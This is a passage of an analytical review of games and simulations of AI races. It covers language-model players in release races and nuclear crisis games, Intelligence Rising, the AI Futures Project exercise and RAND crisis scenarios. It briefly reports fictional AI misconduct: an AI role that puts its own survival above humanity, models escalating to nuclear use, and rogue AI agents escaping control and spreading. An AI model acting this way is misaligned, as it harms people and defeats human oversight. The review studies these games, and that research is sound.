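The researchers also trained one program to predict the human players' next choice from the state of the race, and another to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Both did only slightly better than guessing, with balanced accuracy of 54% for humans and 53% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 50% for guessing. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for humans and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Because the predictions were so poor, this is weak evidence that people reacted to their opponents and the model mostly did not.

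The finding in the paper's title, that humans are more diverse, partly reflects how the comparison works. The human records come from 340 people, whereas each model's 60 records come from that model playing itself under the same instructions. One person playing 60 times would probably also look less varied than 340 people. The seven models ranged from 17% to 83% Unsafe, so a simulation that mixed them would have more variety than one that used a single model. It would reproduce the human mixture only if the researchers chose the proportions to match human data.

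### Personas, stories and renamed moves

Researchers often give models personas to try to create variety. Pham and colleagues wrote six descriptions of a company executive, from very cautious to very willing to take risks, based on the same scale of gambles that the human participants faced before their race. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points.

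People's choice of gamble, by contrast, did not predict how often they played Unsafe. That choice is a measurement taken before the race, whereas a persona is an instruction given to the model before every move. If a designer describes an executive as bold and then observes reckless releases, the result is mostly evidence that the model follows instructions.

The story around the game can also affect how a model plays. The team presented the race to Qwen in eight settings with the same rules, replacing Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Over whole races, the share of Unsafe choices differed from that in an abstract version by as much as 34 percentage points. Six settings produced different behaviour from the abstract version when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

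Which letter stands for which move shouldn't matter to a player that understands the game. But this test can't show how much the letters mattered, because the researchers alternated the two codes between repetitions instead of using both in every matched set of races. Other differences between repetitions could have contributed to the result. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, with only 12.5% accuracy in updating the state of the race. The result is a reason to distrust these races and a good reason to rename the moves in future ones.

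Simulated release decisions could have the same problem. The labels "release now" and "delay for safety" carry associations from the model's training text about companies and technology. If the model's choices change when the same options are relabeled P and Q, the wording accounted for at least part of the original result.

### Races between three, four and five companies

Pham and colleagues extended the race to larger groups with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, using 180 races and 6,120 decisions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three companies, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83.7% and 87.0% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the group grew.

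These figures can't resolve the mathematical models' conflicting results on whether more competitors make a race safer, because adding a company also changed the payoffs by splitting the same revenue among more companies. Under the paper's formula, two companies that both play Safe earn 1 point each per round, while five that all play Safe lose 0.2 points each. Longer instructions may also have affected the results. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was about 30 percentage points higher with three companies than with two, but the cause is unclear because the experiment had no matched two-player races.

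The larger races provide new evidence on whether falling behind makes a player less careful. With no persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33.1% when it was last. With the boldest personas, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63.2%) than when last (50.2%). The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human experiment, which is that players that often choose Unsafe tend to be in the lead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano, because its persona had already pushed it close to always or never choosing Unsafe.

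### Models in military crises

The best-known simulations of language models under competitive pressure put them in charge of countries. A military crisis may not resemble a product release, but the studies show how much a game's rules and instructions can affect what the models do.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, now several generations old, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack, with ten runs of each.

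Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the 14 days. Most of the other increases from start to end were not statistically significant. In that scenario, about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose no nuclear actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them about 7% of the time. Military capacity rose for every model, even when no country had attacked another.

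Even in the neutral scenario, the instructions described some countries as wanting to expand their territory, and one as willing to use military force to do so. Rivera and colleagues therefore ran a version without these goals for three of the models. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of them, but GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. For that model at least, the goals contributed to its most extreme choices. This version still described past tensions between the countries, so it did not remove every reason for conflict.

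*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and more elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

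Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was a game with no deadline that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. The count may overstate actual use because it includes any game in which a side reached a certain level on a hidden severity scale, and two of the options above that level are threats to launch, not strikes.

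No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. Payne suggests that training may make models unwilling to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the rules also discouraged concessions, because the side that took the more aggressive action on each turn gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A threat against cities counted in full only after one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which gave players a further reason to reach it. The models could not see the numerical scale, but they saw the results of earlier turns. The same models might have behaved differently in a game that let both sides keep more by backing down together.

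Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and a final warning before a strike. It never deliberately chose full nuclear war, but reached it twice when the game's random accidents pushed a less extreme choice up to the maximum.

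Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios that contained them. In one scenario, the instructions said that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that struck first might have been responding to the deadline, to that warning or to what amounted to an order. Running the same scenario with only the deadline removed would help distinguish these explanations.

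### When a player is given a goal

The War on the Rocks essay describes a small trial that its writers ran after reading both studies. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a long-running border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The writers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the writers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

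The writers propose that escalation in these games comes from the objectives, not from a disposition in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a different explanation, arguing that the models' training data contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Both could be true, since a model might draw on the aggressive strategies in its training data only when it has a goal.

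The trial can't show which of them is right, because it had only a few runs of each version and models can behave differently from one run to the next. It also differed from Payne's games in at least two ways, since his players had pressing stakes and chose from a fixed list. The writers say they don't know which difference mattered, and the choice of model could matter too. In the last version, Red escalated without a fixed list, which suggests that nuclear use doesn't require one. Rivera and colleagues' test without goals partly supports the writers' idea, but in one old model and only for the most severe actions.

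Researchers could separate these explanations by running the game with and without a goal, with and without a menu, and with three different models, in every combination. Playing each of the 12 versions 50 times would take 600 games, which would be unrealistic with human experts but manageable with AI players.

In a simulated release race, a model told to make its company the market leader may release early mainly because of that goal rather than because of the rival. The designer would need to run the race with and without the goal, and with and without the rival, before attributing early releases to competitive pressure.

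### What model players are good for

Language models can help find faults in a game before anyone pays human participants to play it, even if the models play nothing like people. A model that can plan, told to earn as many points as possible, might find loopholes within a few hundred games. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, for example, a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk. If several models misread the same instruction, people may too. And if no player picks any of eight concessions in 21 games, as happened in Payne's tournament, the designer should check whether the rules ever make one worth choosing.

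Researchers can also use models to test far more versions of a game than they could in a human experiment. They could vary who bears the risk, how long the race lasts, how many companies compete and whether each can see the others' progress. Three settings for each would give 81 versions, compared with the three in the human experiment. Most of the 81 might have little effect on the models' behavior, and researchers could test a handful of the others on people. They might miss some important versions this way, because a change that has little effect on models could still affect people.

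The results can suggest what to look for in those human tests. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, at least without a persona, which is another reason to test people with randomly assigned head starts. Claude Opus 5 responded sharply to the level of private risk, while GPT-5.4-nano hardly responded at all. A better test of how people respond to risk would show which model, if either, is closer to human behavior. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text may share the same bias.

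## Role-play games in which people run AI companies

In a role-play game, players represent an AI company, bargain with rivals and governments, and describe their moves in their own words instead of picking them from a list. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who designed and ran it, report that no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. However, the rules gave teams several reasons not to wait.

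### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The idea came from a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, four teams play two governments and two technology companies, typically the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent. A session lasts about four hours and each round covers two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

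Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard power for military action, soft power for influence, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it. Teams also have AI talent, which includes researchers, data and computing power.

Each turn begins with negotiation, in which teams can trade, threaten, promise or plan together. Each team then chooses two policy actions and describes them in its own words. At least one must be public, according to the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The team also assigns all its AI talent, either to basic research that opens up new technologies or to products and capabilities that can raise its budget or power. It can keep this work secret too. Every team commits to its moves before seeing the others'. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together and describes how the world has changed.

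Players settle most uncertain outcomes by rolling dice, and a die succeeds on a 5 or a 6. Suppose a company has six units of talent, rolls one die for each unit it puts into the next technology, and needs one success. It has a 91% chance of reaching the technology that turn if it commits all six units, and a 70% chance if it moves three of them to safety research.

In the game, the most advanced research leads to radically transformative AI (RTAI), which changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. RTAI is either artificial general intelligence, which the game defines as a system that pursues its own goals, or a broad set of specialised AI services.

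A team wins if it develops RTAI safely, or if its budget or one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if a team develops RTAI with too few safety measures. When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator judges how much safety work supports it, and a final dice roll decides whether it is safe.

This invented turn shows how the rules fit together. Alphabet and Tencent are each one step from RTAI. Alphabet tells both governments that safety is urgent, publicly signs a pledge to finish the safety research before going further, and secretly assigns most of its talent to the last breakthrough. The Chinese government publicly offers talks and secretly orders a cyber operation against Alphabet. Alphabet's research succeeds, but the Chinese government steals the technology and passes it to Tencent. The facilitator asks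 both companies whether to deploy or wait. Both deploy because each expects the other to do so.

Suppose the facilitator gives each of two companies' systems a 70% chance of being safe. Each company rolls separately, and the future goes badly if either roll fails. The chance of a good ending is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the combined risk is 51% even though each company took only a 30% risk.

### How the facilitators studied 43 games

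Three people ran the study's 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin facilitated 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 usually had 8 to 12 players and were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies and insurance companies. Only four were for AI companies. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

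The organisers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its main events and ranking the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between companies. Facilitators completed 17 forms, covering 40% of the games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

Alexander Saeri, the paper's fourth author, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. The facilitators then separately listed what they thought policymakers should know, which storylines recurred and how their own views had changed. Saeri led a session in which they grouped these answers and agreed on labels for the groups.

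The findings are therefore mainly what three people remembered and agreed on. The paper mostly describes patterns as occurring in "most games" or "quite a few", and gives few counts. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons for years, which, as they acknowledge, makes their agreement weaker support than three independent reports would be.

### What the company teams did

When all research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. They poached each other's staff and favoured research that would attract more talent. In most games, governments joined in by funding or backing companies. In a large minority of games, the two states competed directly, often by trying to nationalise a company or form a partnership with it.

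Companies also spent much time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, and some of these discussions led to joint safety research. But companies trying to reach RTAI first either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. They put most of their talent into reaching RTAI, then hurriedly assigned some to the missing safety technologies just before deployment.

Teams that behaved this way may still have meant what they said about safety. Safety research helps every company that can use it, but the company that does the research gives up talent it could have used to get ahead. A team could therefore want the research done without wanting to be the only one doing it.

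In most games, teams secretly used underhand tactics while publicly criticising others for unethical behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly carries on. American company teams acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did.

The facilitators list the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all the games. Teams that had neglected their defences often learned near the end that a rival had copied their work. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the bloc that was better at hacking had a reason to steal the other's research.

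In the Armstrong model, a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead, and a theft can suddenly eliminate that lead. In quite a few games, the second-place team also launched an attack to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. A developer that expects a theft or an attack has less reason to believe that a few months of extra testing will be safe.

### Agreements and defections

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and teams often defected from the agreements they made. An optional rule called a defection check lets teams cheat on a treaty. After the teams sign, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be, given the effort the teams put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

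The check may have caused some of this cheating, because it reminded each team, when nobody else was watching, that it could defect. It also gave the teams a clear opportunity to comply. Comparing games with and without the check would show how much difference it made, but the paper does not report which games used it.

Timing probably mattered too. In Han and colleagues' simulations, voluntary commitments worked because a partner could see cheating in the next round and punish it. When teams sign a treaty near the end of Intelligence Rising, there is no later round in which to punish cheating. The facilitators often saw states begin to negotiate only when RTAI was close, and the states usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. When teams did reach a hasty deal, defections often led to a cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

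According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then agreed on strict verification. Yet players rarely prioritised auditing the companies developing RTAI, although an audit could have exposed the secret research.

### The choice to wait

In almost all of the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option of waiting, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, and many players already knew about the risks.

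Three facilitators are more likely to remember correctly that something never happened than that it happened in 60% of games. But the paper does not say how many teams faced the choice between deploying and waiting, and some games ended before that point because one team had become dominant. If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and all had deployed, the underlying rate of waiting could still be as high as about 7%. The facilitators' recollections therefore show, at most, that waiting was rare among players like these under these rules.

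The facilitators also report that pausing AI development before anyone reached RTAI often prevented a catastrophe. This is consistent with the first finding because teams lose less by waiting when none of them has RTAI yet, and they can use the time to negotiate and check their safety work. Once a team can deploy RTAI, it has a chance to win immediately and may lose that chance by waiting.

The evidence that early pauses help is limited. The paper does not report how many there were, and it calls such cautious approaches "perhaps less realistic". Teams that agreed to pause may also have been more cooperative from the start, which would have improved their chances anyway. The rules also connect safety research to the final roll, so doing more of it should improve the outcome of the game whether or not it would in reality.

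In one game that its players wrote up, the Chinese team overpowered its rivals and then spent years checking its system before deploying it. It had little to lose by being careful, because nobody was left to overtake it. Whether this counts as a delay depends on the definition, since the team planned the checks from the beginning instead of stopping over a particular worry.

### What the rules made likely

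The victory conditions discourage waiting. Suppose a company that cares only about winning can deploy now with a 60% chance that its system is safe, or spend another turn raising that chance to 90%. If the chance that a rival wins in the meantime is *r*, waiting gives the company a 0.9 × (1 − *r*) chance of winning, which is better than deploying now only if *r* is below one third.

The answer changes if the company also values a rival's success. If it considers a rival's safe deployment half as good as its own, and the rival's system has a 60% chance of being safe, waiting is better when *r* is below one half. But the briefing slides give a team no credit for a rival's safe deployment. A player who follows them literally has an enmity of 1 in the Armstrong model, meaning that the player considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

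Under these rules, waiting has no value on the last turn because the team will never get to use its safer system. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending each race at random. Players of Intelligence Rising can guess when the end is near because the slides give an expected length of four to six rounds. Some players may also deploy because they have played for hours and want to see how the story ends.

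Waiting is also dangerous in the game because everyone loses if global stability reaches zero. In the paper's example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that pace, it would reach zero within a few more turns even if nobody deployed RTAI. A real developer might also worry about instability, but doesn't face a fixed threshold at which everyone loses.

The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. They also designed the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early. Real progress later came closer to the game's pace than they had expected. That makes the game's pace more realistic, but companies still outpaced governments partly because of how the game was designed.

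Using dice may also have made players more willing to deploy. A single roll decides whether a catastrophe happens, and a bad roll has no consequences for the players outside the game. Someone who would accept a 40% chance of a bad ending in an afternoon's game might never accept that risk with a real product.

The facilitators' rulings also influenced what teams could do. When the American government tried to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. The paper reports that nationalisation was easier in China and often gave China an advantage. The difference may well be realistic, but the games are not independent evidence for it, because the facilitators had built it into their rulings.

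The table separates the main findings in the same way.

| Finding | What the rules or facilitator contributed | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies raced | Safe RTAI wins the game, and progress is fast | To put capability research ahead of safety |
| Teams deceived each other | Secret moves are available every turn | To promise restraint in public and break the promise in private |
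| Teams stole research | Cyber power is a resource, and stolen work can be used at once | To attack often and neglect their own defences |
| Agreements broke down | The facilitator may ask in secret who wants to cheat | To cheat when they could have complied |
| China and its company acted as one | Players know which country each company comes from | To sit together and plan jointly without being told to |
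| Nobody waited to deploy | A rival's safe win earns nothing, and the game is about to end | To turn down an explicit offer to wait |

The most informative choices are those that the rules did not encourage. The victory conditions do not reward treaties for their own sake, so the few agreements to slow down suggest that some players cared about more than winning. The refusal to wait is less informative, because a player who only wanted to win would often have refused too.

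### Whose behaviour the players show

The choice of players affects the central result in two opposite ways. Many players knew about AI risk and some worked on it, so they might wait more often than real executives would. If they didn't wait, executives might be even less likely to. But players were also supposed to act as they thought their characters would. If people in AI-risk circles believe that companies are reckless, they will play them recklessly, and the result will reflect that belief.

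The study cannot separate these explanations, though the facilitators say that players generally portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end. Only four games were run for AI companies, and their results aren't reported separately, so we can't tell whether people who work at such companies would play the role differently.

Players may also have known little about the jobs they were playing. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version of the game with eight players, whose roles included the chief executive and head of AI at both Alphabet and Tencent. Many players had some idea what an American president cares about, but not what a technology executive or the head of an AI lab does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players later became more knowledgeable and more confident in their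 roles, but warn that confidence may not make a portrayal accurate.

The standard game has only two company teams, often one from the United States and one from China. The facilitator introduces start-ups as events, although the paper acknowledges that start-ups were producing the most innovative AI. The game therefore gives little insight into competition between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which operate in the same country and sell to many of the same customers.

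Facilitators could test how much the rules matter by changing one at a time. They could tell half the groups that the game will continue for at least two turns after anyone deploys RTAI, or that every team wins if the first RTAI is safe. If many of these teams waited, the final turn or the victory conditions would explain much of the original result. If they still refused to wait, the result would be better evidence of how people think companies behave.

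### How the designers defend the game

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and so may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Their players were mostly young, well educated and well off, and came from Europe and North America. The researchers call for other teams in other parts of the world to design and run similar games.

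The designers defend the game mainly as a way to teach and to explore possible futures. A player who has lost a research lead to hackers may remember the importance of security better than someone who has read about it. They also argue that a few companies and governments hold most of the power over advanced AI, so a game with four teams can still produce plausible stories. In earlier free-form games, they tried adding teams that had neither access to advanced AI research nor authority over it, and these teams rarely made much difference.

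Avin and colleagues also cite forecasting research in support of role-play. In experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, both experts and novices were bad at predicting decisions in real conflicts when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the conflict with each other predicted the decisions much more accurately. This is a good reason to try role-play when several parties react to one another. But those researchers could compare the predictions with what had happened, and nobody can yet do that for RTAI.

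One of CSER's stated aims for the game is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students. An exercise can do that well without giving a fair estimate of how often companies would take a risk. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to reckless use of unsafe technology. The games show how such a race could unfold, but they can't validate the alarm, because the designers already thought a race was plausible and built the game around one.

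Beyond teaching, the paper also recommends that governments consider nationalisation early, so that they don't have to attempt it in a hurry. The games are a useful source for this idea because players often tried nationalisation late and under pressure. Judging whether nationalisation would make real AI safer requires other evidence.

### The AI Futures Project exercise and other games

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit organisation behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs another well-known exercise. In the scenario, AI systems help build their successors and surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the game with about a dozen people. The roles included the American president and the president's chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone working on AI safety. Each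 round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace given in *AI 2027*.

Adler played the AI itself. A dice roll at the start determined what the AI valued, and Adler had to pursue those values, whereas in Intelligence Rising dice determine at the end whether a system is safe. His AI would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. This design lets a game show how an unsafe system might behave after release and whether the human players would notice. It also makes the outcome depend on how well one person can imitate an intelligence greater than their own, which Adler admits he could not do.

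The starting assumptions can strongly affect who wins. In one game, the American president was unusually worried about AI and led a successful international agreement to pause it, and the human players won easily. In another, the Chinese government was worried instead, and players ran the leading companies the way they expected those companies to behave. China had little to offer the United States in return for a pause, and the AIs won easily. These were single games, and the organisers had decided in advance which government would want to pause. The results suggest how much influence each government would have over an agreement, but not whether either would seek one.

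The exercise is also not independent of the scenario behind it. The scenario's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that wargames helped inform the scenario. A game that ends much as *AI 2027* does adds little support for the scenario, because the same group's ideas shaped both. A member of the *AI 2027* team also facilitated Adler's game. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the organisation was calling for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be delayed until 2040. Like the designers of Intelligence Rising, its facilitators may have strong views on the decisions their players face.

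A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* had played both the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, and another game that took an hour and a half. They thought they had learned about as much from the shorter game. In both, they wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but found that the game master had time only for quick rulings.

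Other designers have given companies a larger part. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a trial of an early version of The Endgame, which has about 40 players in roles that include OpenAI, Anthropic, venture capital investors and the Chinese government. Lux Capital's *No Man's Land* puts eight players in charge of American AI companies, politics and defence, and makes them trade safety against capability. These games could represent commercial pressure better than Intelligence Rising does, because they include investors or several companies in one country.

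In December 2024, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) ran a three-hour teaching game called Age of Intelligence for 30 students and staff. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies, and two other players were an environmental activist and an investigative journalist who could expose questionable deals. Adding a journalist would be useful in a study of release decisions, because a company that expects exposure may be less willing to neglect safety in secret.

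In Contrary Research's game, five teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master determines what happens without rolling dice. This removes the luck of a final roll, but makes the outcome depend on the language model's judgement and any bias in it. The game's world is also based on *AI 2027*, so it shares some of the same starting assumptions.

These accounts are more useful for comparing the games' designs than their results. To find out whether company teams behave differently when they have investors, journalists or domestic rivals, the organisers would need to record after every game whether each team could deploy, what it knew about the risk, whether it waited, and why.

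### Whether playing changes people's views

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that playing Intelligence Rising can change people's beliefs considerably. Players became more willing to discuss the possibility of AI transforming society, and more aware that other groups could defeat a well-meant plan. Early in a game, they tended to worry about privacy, false information and biased algorithms, but later they usually turned to catastrophic risks.

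These are the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. The rules may also have contributed to the change in topic, because the technologies become more dangerous as the game goes on. CSER says the organisers survey participants before and after playing, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention separate research using surveys and interviews. The team does not appear to have published the results yet.

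A study of these games could measure whether they change players' views on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that did this for a talk and discussion about AI risk, with 89 people answering before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people with little prior knowledge of the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of those who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

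If a game had a similar effect, the average change would depend heavily on who played. Students new to the subject might change their minds far more than the experienced players in many of the Intelligence Rising games. A survey taken right after the game would not show whether the change lasted, and even a lasting change would not show that the new view was more accurate.

In Intelligence Rising, two teams that take the same risk can end in success or catastrophe depending on the final dice roll. Researchers could use this to check what players are learning, by comparing the views of players whose roll succeeded with those of players whose roll failed at the same odds. If the players who saw a catastrophe became much more worried about AI than the others, part of what they learned would have come from chance.

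## Crisis games about advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, two of the four teams run AI companies. RAND's crisis games mostly put players in government, and the AI system that causes the crisis usually exists before the game starts. The RAND games are therefore evidence about how states might respond to advanced AI, but only indirect evidence about the commercial pressure on a developer with a product to launch.

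### How a "Day After" exercise works

Most of these games run on a RAND platform called Infinite Potential and use its "Day After" format, in which players advise on a crisis that has just broken out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed description of one scenario, called Robot Insurgency. In a two-hour session, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefing, the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared and recommend a response.

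The crisis usually worsens in the second turn. The designers write both turns in advance, so players can't prevent the second crisis by giving good advice in the first. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading around the world.

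RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Of these, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, including 11 of the 12 players in the third session. All 11 players in the fourth session were current or former government officials.

Notetakers record which issues the players argue about, which capabilities they wish the government had, and which "playbooks" (response plans prepared in advance) they want. RAND analysts then compare notes across sessions. This mainly produces a list of needs, with few counts of how many groups chose each option. That suits the games' purpose, which Rich Girven of RAND describes as preparedness, not prediction. By late 2025, his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports a total in the hundreds.

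### Use it or lose it

RAND ran the Cyber Surprise scenario six times in 2025, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials again played the members of the Principals Committee.

The game begins when American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse, write and patch code. As China rapidly patches its systems, the United States starts to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove its involvement. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI system may have escaped its operators'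 control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", because the United States might lose its way into Chinese networks if it waited.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sabotage gains the United States 10 points if China ordered the attacks and loses it 10 points if China did not, because it starts a needless conflict. If officials think China is 60% likely to be responsible, acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If they could identify the attacker by waiting a week, they would act only if it was China, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points if the access was certain to last. Waiting would therefore be the better choice as long as the access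 had more than a one-in-three chance of lasting the week.

But if officials expect to learn nothing during the week, waiting can't be worth more than 2 points, and any chance of losing the access is a reason to act immediately. Missing intelligence can therefore have opposite effects. Doubt about who is responsible makes sabotage less attractive, and at 50% sabotage is worth nothing, but having no prospect of resolving that doubt removes the main reason to wait.

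The players also lacked reliable information about what LING MAO could do and how far comparable American models had progressed. Losing the existing ways into Chinese networks would be a temporary setback if an American system could soon find new ones, but otherwise the loss might last. The players' fear of a lasting shift in the balance of power could make the risk of retaliation seem worth taking.

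LING MAO's first visible effect is to make China's own networks harder to break into. The cyberattacks follow so soon afterwards that it is hard to tell whether players would have escalated over the lost access alone. The prepared courses of action could also have influenced them. If the list included sabotage, the designers were partly responsible for the players' willingness to consider it.

### Beliefs about a lasting lead

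Fear of a permanent disadvantage also shaped the advice in another scenario, Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of it. The players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

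Players who believed that reaching AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

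This fits Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's mathematical result that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. But the players came with their own beliefs, and those who already favoured a hard line on China may also have found it easier to believe that an advantage would last. RAND could test the effect by telling half the groups that any lead would disappear within six months and the other half that it would be permanent.

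### What recurs across sessions

All four Robot Insurgency groups debated who had carried out the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want to deter further action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

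The same problem arose in Cyber Surprise and in the Societal Warfare scenario. RAND ran the latter seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, according to *Infinite Potential*, its report on those games. In that scenario, China exploits public anger about AI and job losses, and later attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify the attacker soon enough to respond.

Players kept asking who was responsible, which is unsurprising because the designers had made the attacker hard to identify in these scenarios. The finding that players would have responded very differently depending on the answer is more informative. Their repeated calls for playbooks are weaker evidence, because RAND designed the exercises to find out which playbooks people wanted.

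Competition with China also came up repeatedly in 26 games about economic and social disruption, held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included business leaders, former officials and researchers. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the games, players saw that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen instability at home, while slowing down could weaken the United States economically and geopolitically, and they found no easy answer. A company deciding when to launch a model may face different competitive pressures from a country deciding how fast to adopt AI.

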